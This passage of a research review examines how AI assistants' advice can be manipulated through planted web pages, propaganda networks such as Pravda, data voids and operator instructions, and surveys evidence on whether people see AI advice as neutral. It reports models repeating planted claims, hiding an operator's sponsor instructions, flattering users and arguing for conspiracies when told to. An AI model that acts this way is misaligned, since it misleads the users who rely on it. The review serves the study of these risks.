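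These rates would not carry over directly to an emergency, because the questions already contained the false claim or an invented term, as if the user had heard it elsewhere. Someone who asks only whether to evacuate might never encounter the planted page. The attacker also has to prepare. Pages on an established website, or on a new one that the researchers had submitted to Google, appeared in 42.3% of answers, which implies that pages on new websites left for search engines to find almost never appeared. Even on the established website, new pages took up to two days to enter Google's index. An attacker who wanted to exploit the first hours of an emergency would need a site that search engines visit more often, such as a popular forum.

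Outdated information is a danger even without an attacker. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found that search-based models often answer from the short previews in search results without opening a page. About 6.4% of those answers were out of date, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. An answer based on an old preview could direct someone to a road that a fire has since closed.

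### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-studied attempt to influence assistants on a state's behalf is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources in dozens of languages. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites had only 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, infers that the articles are meant for AI models rather than people, a tactic that researchers call LLM grooming. Low readership alone would be weak evidence of this, since the network may have failed to attract readers. But John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, stated this aim in January 2025, when he told a Russian audience that by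 spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

Researchers have mostly tested claims about war and politics, such as the false story that President Zelensky banned Donald Trump's platform Truth Social. These tests are evidence of whether a state can get planted claims into assistants' answers, but they don't show how assistants respond to requests for emergency advice.

NewsGuard's audit alarmed many people. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) ran their own test and challenged the audit in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. Two sources from 2026 give newer figures. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* covers false news claims in general, and NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reports a joint experiment with NewsGuard.

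| Test | Questions | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 Pravda claims, each asked neutrally, as if true, and by someone trying to produce misinformation | 450 from ten chatbots | 33.6% repeated the claim; 12.4% linked to Pravda sites |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions: five from NewsGuard, three on widely debunked claims, five on obscure Pravda stories | 416 from four chatbots | 5% supported the claim; 8% linked to Pravda sites |
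| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Ten false claims in the news | Eleven chatbots | More than 28% repeated the claim |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 15 claims spread by Russia, China or Iran, each asked neutrally and as if true | 180 from six chatbots | About a quarter failed to debunk the claim fully |

The choice of questions explains much of the gap between the first two tests. A third of NewsGuard's questions came from a "malign actor", sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. Such users do exist, as NewsGuard replies in *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, but the answers they get are weak evidence of what a chatbot tells an ordinary person looking for information.

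Malign questions cannot explain the whole result, however. When NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten chatbots accepted the false premise. Four said yes when asked neutrally whether Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Trump. Alyukov and colleagues asked a neutral version of the first question, "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, lists no Pravda links in the answers.

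Scoring and timing differed too. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted answers that confirmed it. NewsGuard also argues that later tests find different results because fact-checks have since appeared. That is plausible for the Truth Social story, which NewsGuard had publicly debunked by April, but less convincing for the audit as a whole, whose claims went back as far as April 2022.

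The low figure also depends on the questions asked. Alyukov and colleagues averaged over only 13 questions, and all 34 Pravda links came from those about narrow or obscure claims, while the three about widely debunked claims produced none. Only four of the answers with links used the link to support the false claim. The researchers conclude that chatbots cite Pravda because no better source covers the subject, rather than because Russia has successfully groomed them.

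But a page that succeeds because of a data void may still have been planted. Lawfare describes how propagandists can exploit such voids by spreading a story across many fringe outlets. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could do this, but doubt that Pravda does, because it translates pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately instead of concentrating on neglected subjects. At 3.6 million articles a year, though, the network could fill many voids without targeting them. The disagreement is therefore partly about the network's intent, which researchers cannot determine from chatbots' answers.

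Links also can't show what a model learned in training. In NewsGuard's audit, at least 95 of the 151 false answers did not link to Pravda. Some of these may reflect training, but others came from two chatbots that never cite sources, and the same stories also appear on other websites. Some developers take precautions anyway. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports removing Pravda sites from its model's training data.

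Blocking the sites during searches may only lead chatbots to cite the Pravda network's posts elsewhere. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 and began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform. Copilot evidently had not stopped completely, because it supplied almost all the Pravda links in Alyukov and colleagues' test on 22 April.

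The 2026 results support parts of both positions. In NPR's experiment, chatbots failed less often than ordinary search engines, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Claude's answers cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a claim than when it succeeded. In a working paper cited by NPR, the researcher Morgan Wack found that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. In a separate NewsGuard audit, with prompts phrased as typical users would phrase them, Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods 15% of the time, citing Russian state-affiliated media each time. These findings suggest that planted propaganda reaches ordinary users, but mainly on poorly covered subjects and less often than NewsGuard's 2025 headline figure implied.

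### Assistants during real emergencies

Most of the Pravda claims were weeks or months old when researchers tested them, so the audits show little about the first hours of an event. The shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney on 14 December 2025, which killed 15 people, provides some evidence about that period. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, credited a real bystander's heroic actions to an invented man called Edward Crabtree. The bystander was Ahmed al-Ahmed. Startup Daily reports that Grok later attributed the false name to "a newly created website spreading misinformation", but still occasionally repeated it hours after admitting the mistake.

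If that explanation is right, someone planted a false story and an assistant repeated it within about a day of the attack. It is unclear who created the website or whether they intended it for AI assistants. Grok's explanation is also weak evidence, since Grok had just been wrong.

Grok's other errors that week probably had several causes. It dismissed genuine footage of al-Ahmed as old, which looks like a model error. AFP's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025) reports that it also falsely claimed a victim had staged his injuries, which it could have picked up from rumours or made up. The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news* reports that Grok judged a deepfake image of the shooting to be authentic. Someone had fabricated that image, but failing to recognise it was Grok's own error. None of these answers told people where to go or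 how to stay safe.

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found at least 15 major crises between July 2024 and December 2025 in which AI contributed to false information, according to Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*. That total includes deepfakes, so it does not measure how often assistants gave manipulated advice.

In severe weather, an assistant can endanger people just because it lacks information. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) tested a weather-preparedness app built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 69 cases with real alerts from the US National Weather Service. The model gave false reassurance, for example by describing calm conditions, in 26 cases (37.7%) when the app withheld the alerts and in none when the app supplied them. Telling the model to disclose that it could not see alerts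 did not help, and the model still gave false reassurance in 31 cases.

Fadurudeen built the app and classified all the answers himself, using categories he revised after seeing early results. His computer was asleep for 77% of the collection period, so the sample probably lacks many short-lived tornado and flash flood warnings. The 37.7% figure partly reflects the app's design, which required the model to give an assessment. When Fadurudeen asked the same model a plain question about how to prepare in a given place, every reply was a question about what the user was preparing for.

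Nobody had tampered with this app, but the experiment suggests two ways to manipulate one. An attacker could block the alerts, leaving no false page for anyone to find, or an operator could change the model's instructions. In 32 further cases, from American locations with no active alert, the model raised some alarm 87.5% of the time under neutral instructions and never under the app's own, which told it not to invent urgency. A resort that wanted to keep its guests could presumably use instructions to make the model play down real danger, though Fadurudeen did not test this.

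Genuine official data can mislead as well. Fadurudeen's first set of cases included ten tsunami warnings that turned out to be test broadcasts. The app did not filter these out, so it could have presented a test to users as a real warning.

Public safety advice can also go wrong without manipulation. *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry* (Peterson, 2026) links chatbots to wilderness rescues, and a hiker can get lost by following a chatbot's ordinary mistake. *Extreme weather is creating a perfect storm of misinformation* (Bittle, 2026) reports that rumours and conspiracy theories are spreading faster than emergency managers can respond, and are slowing disaster relief. An assistant that searches the web during a disaster may repeat such a rumour even if nobody meant it to.

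### Deliberate attacks and emergency staff

None of these tests or incidents involved someone planting a false evacuation order, outbreak guideline or product warning for assistants to repeat. Concern about such attacks is based on scenarios and on results from other topics. Microsoft's example of a children's game with an unmoderated chat was hypothetical, as were the crises that experts analysed for the think tank Demos, which worked with the Alan Turing Institute. Such exercises can identify plausible attacks but cannot measure how often they would succeed.

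Manipulated advice could do more damage when it goes to emergency staff than to one resident, because a dispatcher or emergency manager passes instructions on to many people. An attacker might submit a false report of a blocked road, which the assistant then includes in its summary for staff, much as a single false recommendation in hospital records misled medical models. Staff might catch the error through their training or other sources, such as radio reports from crews. But they work under time pressure and may be subject to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Fadurudeen mentions a test called DisasterQA, but it measures how accurately models answer ordinary disaster-response questions, not what staff would do with a manipulated answer.

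Some manipulations would be unethical to test on the live web. Guerra and colleagues discarded one invented health claim because it could have harmed anyone who came across it, and a fake evacuation order would be far more dangerous. Fadurudeen's method is safer because it replays stored alerts without publishing anything. Researchers could add a planted page that contradicts a real alert and record which one the assistant follows. They could then show the assistant's answers to emergency staff in a training exercise and see whether anyone acts on them.

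## Do people see AI advice as neutral?

Writers on AI often assume that people see an assistant's advice as neutral. For example, *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) argues that users experience a model's answers as if they were neutral and showed deep understanding, but the paper is conceptual and has no new data. Surveys and experiments support the assumption for some people and some comparisons, and contradict it for others.

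### Trusting an answer and thinking it neutral

Pollsters ask about trust far more often than about neutrality. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) asked 2,002 UK adults in December 2025 how much they trusted the accuracy of information from AI chatbots and five other kinds of source. Each person answered for two of six topics.

| Topic | Trust chatbots at least somewhat | Trust them very much |
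|---|---|---|
| Public services | 70.8% | 23.5% |
| Climate change | 69.8% | 24.4% |
| Legal matters | 69.0% | 18.7% |
| Health | 66.9% | 18.0% |
| Elections | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| Personal relationships | 37.6% | 9.7% |

People trusted experts, search engines, and friends and family more than chatbots, though on climate change they trusted chatbots more than friends and family. They trusted newspapers, television and social media less than chatbots. The topics did not include money or emergencies.

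These figures measure trust in accuracy, so the 66.9% doesn't show that people think AI health advice is neutral. The figures may also be too high for the country as a whole, because the respondents came from an online research platform. Almost 93% of them had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC, and regular users trust chatbots much more than other people do.

In spring 2026, the pollster YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults how much they trusted AI. While 47% trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, only 32% trusted it that much to make unbiased decisions. At least 15% of respondents therefore trusted AI to be accurate without saying they trusted it to be unbiased.

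Other pollsters have asked about bias or neutrality directly, but their wordings are hard to compare. Verasight's *Americans are split on whether generative AI is neutral* describes a survey in which people who called AI a neutral tool also had to agree that everything depends on how it is used. Someone could agree with that and still expect a company to use the tool to sell things. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) combines bias with discrimination, which may make respondents think of unfair treatment of certain groups rather than slanted advice. *Poll* (2026), from the American news service The Center Square, combines "accurate" and "unbiased" in one question, so a distrustful answer could refer to either.

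| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, US, June 2025 | Is generative AI a neutral tool? | 35% yes, 39% no, 26% unsure |
| YouGov, US, spring 2026 | Do you trust AI to make unbiased decisions? | 32% a great deal or a fair amount, 56% not much or not at all |
| Ipsos, UK, 2026 | Do you trust AI not to discriminate or show bias? | 38% yes |
| The Center Square, US voters, June 2026 | Do you trust AI for accurate and unbiased information? | 57% not very much or not at all |

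Between 32% and 38% of respondents in the first three surveys believed AI was neutral. But none of the four questions mentions a seller, a sponsor or the operator's own interests. Many respondents may have been thinking of political bias, so the answers are weak evidence of how many people suspect commercial influence on advice about drugs or investments.

### What people mean by unbiased

For *Where Information Comes From*, the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI) interviewed 53 people in the United States and India who used chatbots at least weekly. Some worried about bias in chatbots, while others considered them less biased than other sources. Two Americans expressed the second view, one of them reasoning that chatbots "don't have an opinion". An Indian interviewee called them "nothing but a library". CNTI reports that several Americans thought chatbots were unbiased because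 they draw on news outlets with different points of view.

Many of the Indian interviewees used chatbots to escape the bias of the mainstream media, although models learn largely from that same media. At least one interviewee worried that a chatbot might promote products without disclosing a financial interest. Neither group knew much about how chatbots work. Interviews like these can't show how common each view is.

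Opinions were similarly mixed in *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of why LGBTQ+ people use or avoid chatbots for health and relationship advice. Several respondents thought chatbots did not inherently favour any human position. Others were sceptical, apparently because they felt that supposedly neutral answers suit a default user, often a white, heterosexual Western man. Even participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a study of flattering models, sometimes described the AI's personal advice as objective.

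People do notice bias when they compare political answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which 10,007 Americans judged anonymised answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. They rated Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Telling a model to be neutral significantly reduced the slant they perceived, particularly among Republicans.

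These participants were looking for slant and had two answers to compare. Someone who asks an assistant about blood pressure tablets sees only one, and although most people have a sense of which political party a sentence favours, they have no such sense for drug companies.

### The machine heuristic

The main psychological explanation for why people might see AI advice as neutral is the machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that machines are precise and have no feelings or stake in the matter. S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher, described it in 2008 in work on how people judge online information. When readers notice a sign that a machine produced something, they apply the rule without examining the content. The early research studied systems that recommend news, long before today's assistants existed.

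If the heuristic works this way, the label alone should change people's judgement. To test this, researchers show everyone the same text but tell a random half that it came from a machine and the other half that it came from a person. Any difference in the ratings beyond chance must come from the label.

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) cites several such experiments as support for the heuristic. Studies by Waddell and by Chae and Tewksbury found that partisan Republicans rated news and fact-checks credited to AI as less biased than those credited to people. Moon and colleagues found that people were less inclined to defend their existing beliefs when a correction about COVID-19 came from an AI rather than human experts. In a broader American sample, Craig and Choi found that AI labels reduced hostile media bias, the tendency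 to see coverage as slanted against one's own side.

All these experiments involved news or disputed facts, and the alternative to AI was typically a human source that some readers already distrusted. The AI label may have worked because it removed a person readers suspected of opposing their views, rather than because it made the text seem objective. Readers can also think a machine is less biased and still not believe it. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Waddell in which readers often found news attributed to machines less credible.

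### A test on COVID-19 conspiracy beliefs

Ballot and colleagues found that an AI label made health corrections less persuasive, although they had expected it to make these more persuasive too. Their final sample was 554 people in the US and UK with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine. Each described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100.

Two groups then debated the theory for three rounds with Claude Sonnet 4, which tried to talk them out of it. The researchers told one group that their partner was an AI and the other that it was a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. For the second group, they added delays and spelling mistakes to make the human partner believable. In both groups, the model rewrote its replies in a human-like tone. A control group chatted with the model about the fire department instead.

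Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 7 points with the AI label and about 13 with the human label, and rose by almost 1 in the control group. Participants also rated their partner's neutrality, for example by saying whether its position came from an objective analysis. The partner labelled AI scored 0.68 points lower on a seven-point scale. Expressed as a standardised difference, this is

d = (average with AI label − average with human label) ÷ standard deviation = −0.52

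If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 70% of people in the human-label group rated their partner as more neutral than the AI-label group's average rating. People also found the AI more threatening to their freedom and self-image.

Perceived neutrality statistically accounted for 3.9 points of the roughly 6-point gap in persuasion. But participants rated neutrality after the debate, so some may have rated their partner neutral because it had persuaded them.

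Among people who knew their partner was an AI, however, those with a stronger machine heuristic tended to see it as more neutral (a correlation of 0.51, where 1 would be a perfect match). This correlation is compatible with the AI label's lower average. Suppose that half of the AI-label group holds the heuristic and rates the partner 5 for neutrality, while the other half rates it 3. The group's average is 4, which is below a human-label average of 4.7, even though half the group gave a higher rating than that. The heuristic may therefore influence some people strongly without making the AI label an advantage overall.

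The correlation calls for some caution because the questionnaire measured the heuristic with statements such as "AI is better than humans at discussing my beliefs". Agreeing with that is closer to liking AI than to thinking machines are objective. Also, participants answered these questions after the debate, so those who had enjoyed it may just have rated everything highly.

The study also had no debates with an unlabelled partner, so we can't tell whether the AI label lowered perceived neutrality or the student, journalist and social worker seemed especially neutral. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, which may have left more trusting participants in the human-label group. The blunt, human-like tone may also have seemed odd coming from an AI. When Boissin and colleagues ran a similar experiment on conspiracy theories in general, they found no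 meaningful difference between the labels.

### Preferring algorithms and avoiding them

Some older research examines whether people follow a machine's advice, which is different from whether they think it neutral. According to a summary by Schneiders and colleagues, Logg and colleagues found that people followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm, whether they were estimating numbers, making forecasts or predicting romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues called this "algorithm appreciation".

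Dietvorst and colleagues had found the reverse in 2015. In their experiments on algorithm aversion, people who saw an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when it outperformed a human forecaster. In medicine, Longoni and colleagues found in 2019 that people resisted care from AI partly because they expected it to overlook what was unique about them. A patient might therefore reject a machine because it treats everyone alike, which is one meaning of impartial. People can have either kind of aversion without believing that the machine is biased.

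People may also prefer AI advice when they don't know it comes from AI. Schneiders and colleagues showed 100 people in the UK legal advice written by lawyers or by a language model, and told only half of them which was which. Those who didn't know the source were significantly more willing to act on the model's advice than on the lawyers', and a second experiment with 78 people confirmed this. A label cannot explain this preference, but some participants may have guessed the source, since 110 other people could tell the two kinds of text apart more often than chance.

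Bertina and Shakeri describe a similar preference in a study of 50 personal dilemmas from newspaper advice columns. Participants rated ChatGPT's answers as more balanced than the columnists', but still preferred to consult a human about their own problems. Ratings of balance are a closer measure of perceived neutrality than willingness to act on advice, but the wording of the answers may have affected these ratings as much as any belief about machines did.

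Labels can still affect how an adviser comes across. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), participants watched a person and an AI perform tasks such as finding a faint pattern in one of two noisy images. Participants judged the AI to be more confident, even though the two performed identically. The effect was smaller when the task was to categorise emotions, and a further experiment traced it to people's prior beliefs about each agent's ability. Perceived confidence and perceived neutrality are different, but both may depend on what people already think machines are good at.

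### Why the results differ

How neutral AI seems depends a lot on which humans people compare it with. Republicans in the labelling experiments compared AI with human sources of news and fact-checks, while Ballot's participants compared it with a student, a journalist or a social worker who was willing to discuss their beliefs. Republicans could think AI less biased than a newsroom and still find its political answers slanted to the left, as Republicans did in the experiment with 24 models.

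The topic matters as well. UK adults trusted chatbots much less on relationships than on law or health, which fits the smaller effect that Colombatto and Fleming found for emotions. YouGov also asked Americans how AI's abilities compare with those of professionals:

| Task | AI is better | About equal | AI is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting weather patterns | 33% | 23% | 22% |
| Predicting stock-market trends | 26% | 23% | 27% |
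| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 21% | 38% |

These answers are about ability, but they suggest that an AI label would help an adviser less in medicine than in weather forecasting. If perceived neutrality follows the same pattern, results from one field will not reliably predict results in another.

Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about AI when the stakes are high, and cite research in which people trusted medical advice less when it carried an AI label. The UK survey doesn't clearly support this, since trust in chatbots was almost as high for health as for public services. But that question was about information in general, and a person may trust a chatbot to explain a disease and still want a doctor to decide on their own treatment.

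People who use AI more also trust it more. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news and what it means for journalism* (2026) reports that 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. The British consumer organisation Which? found that 64% of frequent users trusted AI search tools to a reasonable or great extent, compared with 31% of less frequent users. Enock and Margetts found that regular users had 3.3 to 4.5 times the odds of trusting chatbots, depending on the topic. If half of less frequent users trusted them, fourfold odds would mean 80% of regular users did.

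Experience might create this trust, but people who already trust AI are also more likely to use it. Many of the people CNTI interviewed remembered getting wrong answers but kept using chatbots, which seems to conflict with Dietvorst's finding that mistakes put people off. But CNTI recruited only weekly users, so it missed anyone who had given up after a bad answer. Experience also doesn't guarantee that people see AI as neutral, since Ballot's participants had all used chatbots before.

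The results may also depend on when a study was done. The algorithms in Logg's and Dietvorst's experiments were not conversational assistants, and people have since seen years of news about chatbots that make mistakes or manipulate their users. Ballot and colleagues suggest that this news has made people warier. In the UK, the share who thought products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026, according to Ipsos. This shows a decline in general enthusiasm. To show that people also see AI as less neutral, researchers would have to ask the same people about neutrality over several years.

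### Who sees AI advice as neutral?

Roughly a third of adults in the American and British surveys call AI neutral or trust it to be unbiased. People who already believe that machines judge better than humans are probably the most likely to think so. Regular users trust AI's accuracy more, but researchers have not established that these users also consider it more neutral.

The evidence that people see AI as neutral is strongest for news and disputed facts, when they compare it with a journalist or fact-checker they suspect of taking sides. In the most direct experiment on health, people considered an AI less neutral than a human they had no particular reason to distrust. There is no comparable experiment on financial or emergency advice, and the surveys did not ask whether people thought a company had paid to influence an answer. Users could therefore watch for political bias in an assistant's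 answers but never suspect that a company had paid for it to recommend a particular pension fund.

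## What makes AI advice seem impartial?

The belief that machines are objective is only one possible reason people think an assistant's advice is impartial. Users also see no salesperson, and they get one finished answer instead of competing sources. The answer often comes with citations, a confident tone and a friendly manner. It may agree with what they already think, and the assistant's earlier answers were probably good. Researchers have tested most of these features, but they usually measured trust or belief, so their experiments better explain why people accept an assistant's advice than why they consider it neutral.

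### No visible motive

Someone who knows that a salesperson earns commission will discount some of the praise for an expensive television. The marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright described this defence in their 1994 persuasion knowledge model. People learn over time what sellers want and how they try to get it. When they recognise an attempt to persuade them, they interpret the message differently, for example by seeing a compliment on their taste as a sales tactic.

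The defence works only if people notice that someone has an interest. An advertisement has a logo and a shop's website has a checkout, but an assistant that recommends a supplement from a planted page shows no sign of the seller. A model may also not mention that its operator told it to favour a sponsor. In the flight tests, GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Opus usually did not mention this.

People think about motives when they can see who is speaking. In *When the source is a bot*, Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari (2026) interviewed 30 adults who had just researched health and environmental questions with both Google and Microsoft's Bing-Chat, now called Copilot. When discussing Google, 26 showed awareness of commercial interests. One physiotherapy student avoided videos whose makers seemed to be branding themselves. Nobody asked why the chatbot had chosen its sources or what expertise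 those sources had. That fits the idea that merging sources into one answer hides motives, but people can be suspicious without asking questions, and the researchers did not measure which motives people attributed to the chatbot.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* comes closer to measuring the motives people attribute to AI. Participants rated a model's "moral trust", a combined score for six qualities including goodwill, integrity and truthfulness. A model that took their side in a personal conflict scored 6% higher in one experiment and 9% higher in another than a model that took the other side, but the combined score cannot isolate goodwill. A person could also believe that a model means well and still suspect that its operator sells influence over the answers.

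People may still trust an AI model that has an agenda. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. People who talked to the model promoting the theory rated it as more informative and more collaborative, and reported greater trust in AI afterwards, than people who talked to the debunking model. Because both models were told to argue a side, the comparison does not show how people would have rated a model that wasn't.

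If suspicion of human motives makes AI seem impartial, AI should gain the most trust among people who distrust the human alternative. Landrum (2026) reports that clinicians kept an overall credibility advantage in health advice, but that people sceptical of traditional medical authority may judge AI guidance more favourably. Labelling experiments with Republican readers of news and fact-checks also fit this prediction. Neither result proves that motives are the reason, because a person who distrusts doctors may doubt their competence rather than their honesty.

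### One finished answer

A page of search results lists a manufacturer, a hospital and a newspaper under their own names, so the reader can see some of their disagreements and choose among them. An AI assistant merges these sources into a single text. The reader cannot easily tell which sentence came from the manufacturer, or which sources the assistant read and left out.

Dabran-Zivan's team watched how people cope with this. In the summer of 2023, each participant advised an imaginary friend, short of money, who was thinking of buying an expensive juice detox kit. Half used Bing-Chat first and then Google, and the rest started with Google. Everyone then picked a second question from a list of ten, which included whether children should take Ritalin, and used the two tools in the opposite order. The researchers observed the searches over Zoom and interviewed people for about an hour afterwards.

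| What participants did or said | Google | Bing-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Judged whether the content was plausible or fitted what they knew | 25 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Compared sources | All 30 consulted at least three | Half opened links that the chatbot supplied |
| Judged the source | 23 opened official or academic sources | 12 judged the chatbot by the names of the sources it cited |
| Searched for or asked about the scientific consensus | None | None |
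| Assumed that the machine was objective or right | None | About 12 |

Dabran-Zivan and colleagues found that people used Bing-Chat's links to check whether the chatbot had summarised its sources correctly, which the researchers call "representation evaluation". Only four participants neither did this nor mentioned it. Opening the links looks like careful checking, but it answered a different question from the one people asked when using Google, which was whether several reliable sources agreed.

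Comparing an assistant's summary with its sources won't expose a planted page if the summary is accurate. Suppose a seller publishes three pages that appear independent and agree with one another, like those in Chen and colleagues' false-consensus test. A careful user opens all three links, sees that the assistant summarized them accurately, and becomes more confident in the advice, even though the seller wrote all three pages.

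This study's evidence for the machine heuristic is weaker than the contrast between 12 and zero makes it seem. One participant said, "This technology knows everything", which expresses faith in the chatbot's knowledge more than in its neutrality. Google also gave people little to apply the heuristic to, since at the time it mostly listed pages that others had written. Participants were aged 18 to 39, lived in one country and mostly had little experience with chatbots. The researchers present the study as evidence that these habits exist, not of how common they are. Being watched probably also made people check more than they would at home.

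Google's AI summaries have since narrowed the difference between the two kinds of search. Dabran-Zivan and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center study that tracked the browsing of 900 American adults. When an AI summary appeared, people were less likely to click on a search result and more likely to end their browsing session. They were also less likely to click on the summary's sources than on ordinary results.

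Merging different views into one answer may also change what people buy. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes research at the University of California, San Diego, in which people were more likely to buy a product after reading an AI summary of online reviews than after reading one written by a human. The models also made up information in 60% of cases when the researchers asked them about the products. A summary could increase purchases by leaving out complaints, even if readers didn't think it was impartial, so the result is better evidence that merging hides competing views than that it makes the answer seem neutral.

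### Citations, confidence and fluency

A citation suggests that someone else stands behind a claim and that the reader could check it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether citations increase trust even when they are irrelevant. In March 2024, 303 people each put ten questions of their own to a website that passed them to ChatGPT. The site showed answers of up to three sentences with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw relevant sources, and others saw sources picked at random from earlier participants' questions. Because the same model wrote all the answers and the citation conditions were assigned randomly, the answers should have been about equally accurate across the groups.

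Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and that five citations raised trust no more than one did. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones. That advantage disappeared for answers whose random citations people had checked. They rated these answers 7.55 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that chance could explain.

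People checked the citations of only 193 of the 1,976 answers, just under 10%, and checking meant no more than hovering over a number to see the web address. Those who checked gave lower ratings. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that distrust leads people to check, although seeing an irrelevant address could also have caused the distrust. They asked only one question about trust, so we can't tell whether citations made the answers seem neutral, accurate or just well prepared.

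*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a preregistered American experiment, also found that links and citations increased trust, even when they were wrong or invented. A planted page has an advantage over an invented citation because its link works and leads to text that supports the claim.

In the same experiment, people trusted an answer less when they were shown how confident the model was, whether the stated confidence was high or low. This may be because any such display reminds readers that the answer could be wrong. If so, people trust an ordinary answer more because it lacks that reminder. Its tone doesn't reveal manipulation either, since the models in the drug-advertising study expressed the same confidence with and without the advertisement.

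Researchers have found it harder to isolate fluency. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) told Gemini 2.0 to vary its competence, meaning how capable and coherent it seemed, over three levels. Moving from the lowest to the highest level raised trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale. This effect is very large, but a model told to be less competent may also give worse answers, which people would be right to trust less. A test that isolated fluency would present the same correct and incorrect claims in both polished and clumsy prose.

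### A conversational manner

In September 2026, several news outlets reported that chatty chatbots make people believe false health advice. The reports were based on an experiment with 477 American adults, which Liao and Sundar describe in *Chat but Verify*. Participants thought they were testing a new health assistant called Aida, but the researchers had scripted the conversation and included false claims, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

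Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026) describes the two versions of Aida. One greeted people, made small talk, recalled details from earlier in the chat and displayed its replies letter by letter, as if typing. The other did none of this. Both made the same false claims. According to McVerry's *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (2026), people who talked to the chatty version found the information more credible.

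However, the chatty version did not seem more objective or accurate. Liao and Sundar trace its effect to what they call the negative machine heuristic, the belief that machines are mechanical, cannot make subjective judgements and do not recognise emotions. Friendly conversation weakened this belief, and the weaker it was, the more people trusted Aida. The style therefore removed a reason to doubt the advice but did not make it seem more neutral. Someone can find an assistant pleasant and believe its recommendations without considering whose interests it serves.

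Participants saw the false claims for about eight seconds and could not steer the conversation, whereas real users can reread an answer and ask follow-up questions. Real users also talk to the same assistant for months, which might strengthen or weaken the effect of a friendly manner.

In other experiments, friendliness also had some influence, though often less than competence. Kadambi and colleagues varied both warmth and competence in the same conversations. Going from minimal to maximal warmth made the model seem 1.3 points more human but raised trust by only 0.6 points, about a quarter as much as competence did. This half of the study had 58 participants, and those in the study as a whole were mostly students, with an average age of 21. Yazan (2026) found that a warm style made people more likely to agree with a chatbot when it was wrong, even though they could search the web.

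Tone may matter more when the advice is unwelcome. One of the sycophancy experiments presented the same arguments in either a friendly or a machine-like tone. In the machine-like tone, taking the user's side raised moral trust by 0.61 points on a scale from 0 to 7. The friendly tone reduced that advantage by 0.63 points, so agreement made practically no difference. People apparently trusted a model more if it agreed with them or was friendly, but doing both added little.

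### Agreement mistaken for objectivity

People often ask for advice to get an outside view. If an AI assistant agrees with them, they may conclude that an impartial adviser has examined the matter and found them right. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, could therefore be mistaken for objectivity.

The sycophancy researchers first measured how often models agree with users. They took 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and readers judge who was at fault. Readers had blamed the writer of every post, but eleven models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

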